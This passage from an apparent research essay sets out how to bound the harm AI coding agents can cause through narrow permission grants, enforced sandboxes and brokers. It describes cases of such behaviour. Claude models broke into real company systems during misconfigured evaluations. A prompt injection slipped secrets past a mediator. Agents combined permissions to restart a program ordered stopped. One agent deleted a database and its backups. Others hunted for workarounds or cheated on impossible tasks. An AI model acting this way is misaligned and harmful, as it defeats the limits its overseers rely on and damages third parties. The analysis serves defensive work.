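| Email | 2,000 messages × $1,000 = $2,000,000 | 1 message × $1,000 = $1,000 |
| Total | $17,100,000 | $34,000 |

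The narrow total is about 500 times smaller. That ratio would stay the same if all the damage figures were wrong by the same factor, but it would change if one of the large figures were badly wrong.

The narrow column also assumes that someone has removed the access token from the repository. Otherwise a single upload could leak it, and the bound would rise above $10 million even if the grants stayed the same.

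Customer records account for $28,000 of the remaining $34,000. Replacing them with invented records would lower the bound to $6,000, plus any harm from some source code reaching the registry or the log storage company. No further narrowing of the channels would achieve as much for so little effort.

### When enforcement fails

The first premise is false if the sandbox doesn't enforce its rules. Researchers found flaws in widely used sandboxes in 2026. Smalley's *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (2026) describes one such flaw.

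Suppose a run goes as badly as it can, and that in a fraction f of such runs the sandbox also fails and the agent gains everything in the broad column. The average damage is then at most

(1 − f) × $34,000 + f × $17,100,000

This comes to about $51,000 if f is 0.1% and about $205,000 if f is 1%. Once f exceeds about 0.2%, sandbox failures contribute more to the average than the grants do, and a company would gain more from a second barrier than from tighter grants. If the credentials sit in a broker on another machine and the records are invented, an agent that escapes its sandbox finds much less to misuse.

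Anthropic enforces two of Claude Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms outside the virtual machine's operating system, so they would still work even if the agent took full control of the machine.

Anthropic also found that established tools such as hypervisors held up in its products, while components it wrote itself failed, including the proxy involved in the Cowork leak. This is a concern for the build repair, which depends on a mail broker, an upload broker and a git proxy that few people outside the company will test. These programs should be short, and the company should use a well-tested product where one exists.

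### When the boundary is not where people think it is

The second premise failed in Anthropic's own security tests. The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, in three incidents involving six runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the access open.

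In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first review had missed. This brought the total to seven runs.

These agents were supposed to have no outbound channels, so they should have been unable to cause any harm outside their environment. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's production data. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection, and the two victims that Anthropic had contacted by July had not detected the intrusions.

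Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. If so, they are evidence for enforcing limits rather than trusting a description of them. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) show how to check that limits are enforced. Before each test run, a program attempts the forbidden operations, tries some known ways around the rules, and confirms that permitted operations still work. If a required check fails, they discard the sandbox. A launcher could do the same for the build agent by trying to reach a site that isn't on the allowlist. Such checks find only the openings that somebody thought to test, but one attempted connection to the internet could have exposed the mistake in Anthropic's tests.

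The false statement in the prompt may also have weakened the agents' judgement. In July, Anthropic attributed the break-ins mainly to the faulty setup, since Claude had reason to think that everything it met was part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic partly withdrew this, because the models had explained away considerable evidence that they were on the real internet. One model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

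### Harm within a grant

An agent can do harm without exceeding its grants. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes one that deleted a production database and then its backups. The agent needed no further authority to delete the backups, because the same identity could reach both.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) studies this problem with a coding agent that has to upload a status report. The sandbox blocks all network access, and a separate program, the mediator, sends requests to approved destinations on the agent's behalf. The attacks use hidden text to instruct the agent to do something harmful, such as adding a secret to a request to the approved service.

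With the strict sandbox alone, Singh and Srinivasa observed no harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another, because the uploads failed. Adding the mediator restored the uploads, but it also delivered secrets. They then had the mediator refuse any request containing a complete line from a sensitive file. All the harmless uploads still worked, but two attacks succeeded by sending the secret value without the label in front of it. In a further test, a rule that accepted only an exact report blocked both attacks, but it also rejected two harmless reports with different formatting. Changing the rule to ignore formatting differences fixed this in four final runs.

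These tests used one small model and few tasks, so the percentages mean little. The failures are more informative because each shows what a particular check misses.

Harm within a grant doesn't refute the bounding argument, because the sum already includes the worst outcome of every use. In the build example, the $20,000 for the upload covers a log file filled with customer records. If the bound is higher than the company can accept, the company can restrict the upload's contents, remove the data or withdraw the grant.

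### Messages with no clear maximum

The $1,000 figure for a misleading email is the least reliable in the table. A false report that the build works might confuse people for an hour, or it might lead the release manager to ship software that a hospital depends on. A false accusation sent to the police could ruin someone's life. Nobody can list everything the agent might write in free text, so nobody can identify the worst message.

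Templates partly restore the fourth premise, because a person can read all the possible messages in advance and consider the worst consequence of each. Someone still has to guess how much harm that consequence would do, but they know what the message says and who will read it.

For other messages, it is more honest to bound what the company can count, such as messages and possible recipients. The company can use these counts to compare two grants without a dollar figure.

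In the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove that neither detection nor recovery can substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. Their proof assumes that no review can intercept the action. A draft-only grant allows review before a message goes out, which can intercept it, so by their reasoning the grant counts as prevention, while an alert about a message already sent does not.

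### Small grants that combine

A company that checks each agent's bound separately can miss what several agents can do together. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) models five agents that run a computing facility where the authorities have ordered one program to stop. No agent can restart the program alone from the model's normal starting state, but 10 of the 31 possible groups can (counting single agents as groups). In the smallest such group, a scheduler is permitted to create a standby copy that the order doesn't cover, and a second agent, whose job is to keep services running, is permitted to start the copy.

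If a standby copy already exists, the second agent can restart the program by itself. This could also happen between two build repairs a week apart if the earlier agent leaves a file that the later one uses.

In Sahoo and Shenk's model, what a group can do depends only on its combined permissions, regardless of which agent holds each one. Instead of checking each of the more than a million groups that twenty agents can form, a company can analyse one imaginary agent that holds all their permissions. If that agent can't cause a particular harm, no group can.

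Adding up the damage from each grant separately can still give the wrong total. In the forum thread *"Rights Amplification" term alternate?*, Miller distinguishes ordinary combinations of capabilities from "amplification", in which two capabilities held together give authority that neither gives alone. Suppose one agent may publish encrypted backups and another may post the decryption key. Either act alone does little harm, but together they expose every record. An estimate of the damage per use therefore has to account for what the other grants allow.

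A company can forbid such combinations. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes an agent's scope by its permitted resources R, actions A and kinds of data D, along with a list X of actions that must not be combined. When one agent delegates to another, the resulting scope is

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When one agent delegates to another, the second agent can do only what both scopes permit, and it inherits every prohibition on the first. This rule doesn't apply between two agents that the company started separately.

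To prevent some harms, someone has to inspect what the agents produce together. In controlled experiments in *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), reviewing the combined result cut the rate of prohibited uses getting through from 86% to zero, with no loss of authorised work.

Nagaraj and Lee show that adding more agents doesn't reduce the risk of errors that copies of one model share. A limit on the whole fleet, such as 20 log uploads an hour across all agents, helps because it still applies if every copy misreads the same file.

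### The cost in useful work

Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 coding agents on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy. The policy allowed access to only 205 internet domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Under the policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

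Part of the loss was unavoidable because the policy made seven tasks impossible. The network rules alone ruled out only one of those. On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone reduced it to 66.9%, and adding the network and file restrictions and a fuller lockdown of privileges reduced it by only another 1.8 points.

This is encouraging for outbound limits, but a list of 205 domains is much looser than the build agent's single registry. The strictest sandbox Kim and colleagues tested was closer to the build agent's grant, and agents in it completed only about 2% of similar tasks.

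The losses are fairly predictable. For 32 of the 82 tasks, the benchmark's own solution no longer worked under the policy, and these tasks accounted for 83.5% of the additional failures. A company could therefore replay some past repairs under a proposed grant before giving it to an agent.

Limits based on a model's prediction are less dependable. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained the classifier that his earlier design had lacked and tested it on 100 requests. Fixed limits for each department removed 27.9% of the agents' exposure, weighted by severity, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. But the classifier also withheld at least one necessary permission from 21% of the tasks, and the 84.4% includes these wrongly removed permissions. No version met the standard he had set in advance for enforcing the limits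 automatically. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging such systems by false denials, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

A drop of 7.4 percentage points means about 7 more failed repairs in every 100. If an engineer needs $200 worth of time to finish each one, the limits cost roughly $15 per run. Narrow grants lower the build agent's worst case by about $17 million, so they would be worth that cost if the worst case occurred more than about once in a million runs. A further limit that cost the same but lowered the worst case by only $1,000 would be worth it only if the worst case occurred in more than about 1.5% of runs. Removing the broadest grants is therefore an easy decision, but the final refinements may not be worth their cost.

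### Better judgement and better limits

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, separates the two contributions. At each attempt, the chance that an agent causes an effect outside its permitted scope is

e = a × b

where a is the chance that it tries, and b is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. Better judgement mainly lowers a, and better limits mainly lower b. Halving either one halves the result.

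Bouke examined 22 reported incidents and found that the environment had allowed the effect in 20. This is weaker evidence for limits than it looks, because people are more likely to report a successful attempt than one a proxy blocked.

Measured improvements in judgement are substantial. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The scenario was designed to provoke this behaviour. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to use no more authority than a task needs. This reduced cases of excess authority by 7 percentage points, but they conclude that such training doesn't replace permission checks and sandboxes.

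Noyan's limits reduced exposure by a factor of about 6.4, so the measured gains from limits and judgement do not differ greatly in size. The factor of 500 in the build example is much larger because the original grants were so broad. Many developers start with grants that broad by running the agent under their own account.

A company can also verify a limit more easily than a model's judgement. To match that factor of 500 through judgement alone, a model that causes the worst case once in 1,000 runs would have to improve to once in 500,000. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million test runs without a failure. Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal that misbehaviour as severe as that in its four incidents was possible. A few connection attempts can test an allowlist, though only for the openings someone thinks to try.

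Caution also reduces how much useful work a model does. In *SudoBench* (2026), models given full information about who had authorised what responded correctly to an average of 92% of unauthorised requests, but only 54% of authorised ones.

The two factors also affect each other. Bouke calculates from developers' figures that agents coordinated outside their permitted scope about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved. The harder tasks may differ in other ways, but a limit that makes a task impossible could lower b while raising a. Davidovich and colleagues found that agents mostly responded to blocked actions by looking for another route. In the two tasks they studied most closely, extra work on workarounds explained nearly all the added cost, and across the benchmark the agents hardly ever gave up early.

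Allowing the agent to stop reduces this pressure. Bouke cites a benchmark of impossible coding tasks in which cheating fell from 54% to 9% once the agent could abandon the task. The build agent should therefore have a simple way to report that it can't finish or to ask for more access, and its prompt should describe its real limits.

Once an agent's grants are narrow, most of the remaining harm comes from actions those grants permit. For example, forbidding changes to tests would stop the agent from deleting a failing test, but it would also prevent it from fixing a test that is wrong. If the agent is allowed to edit tests, preventing a bad edit depends on its judgement or on a reviewer who reads the commit.
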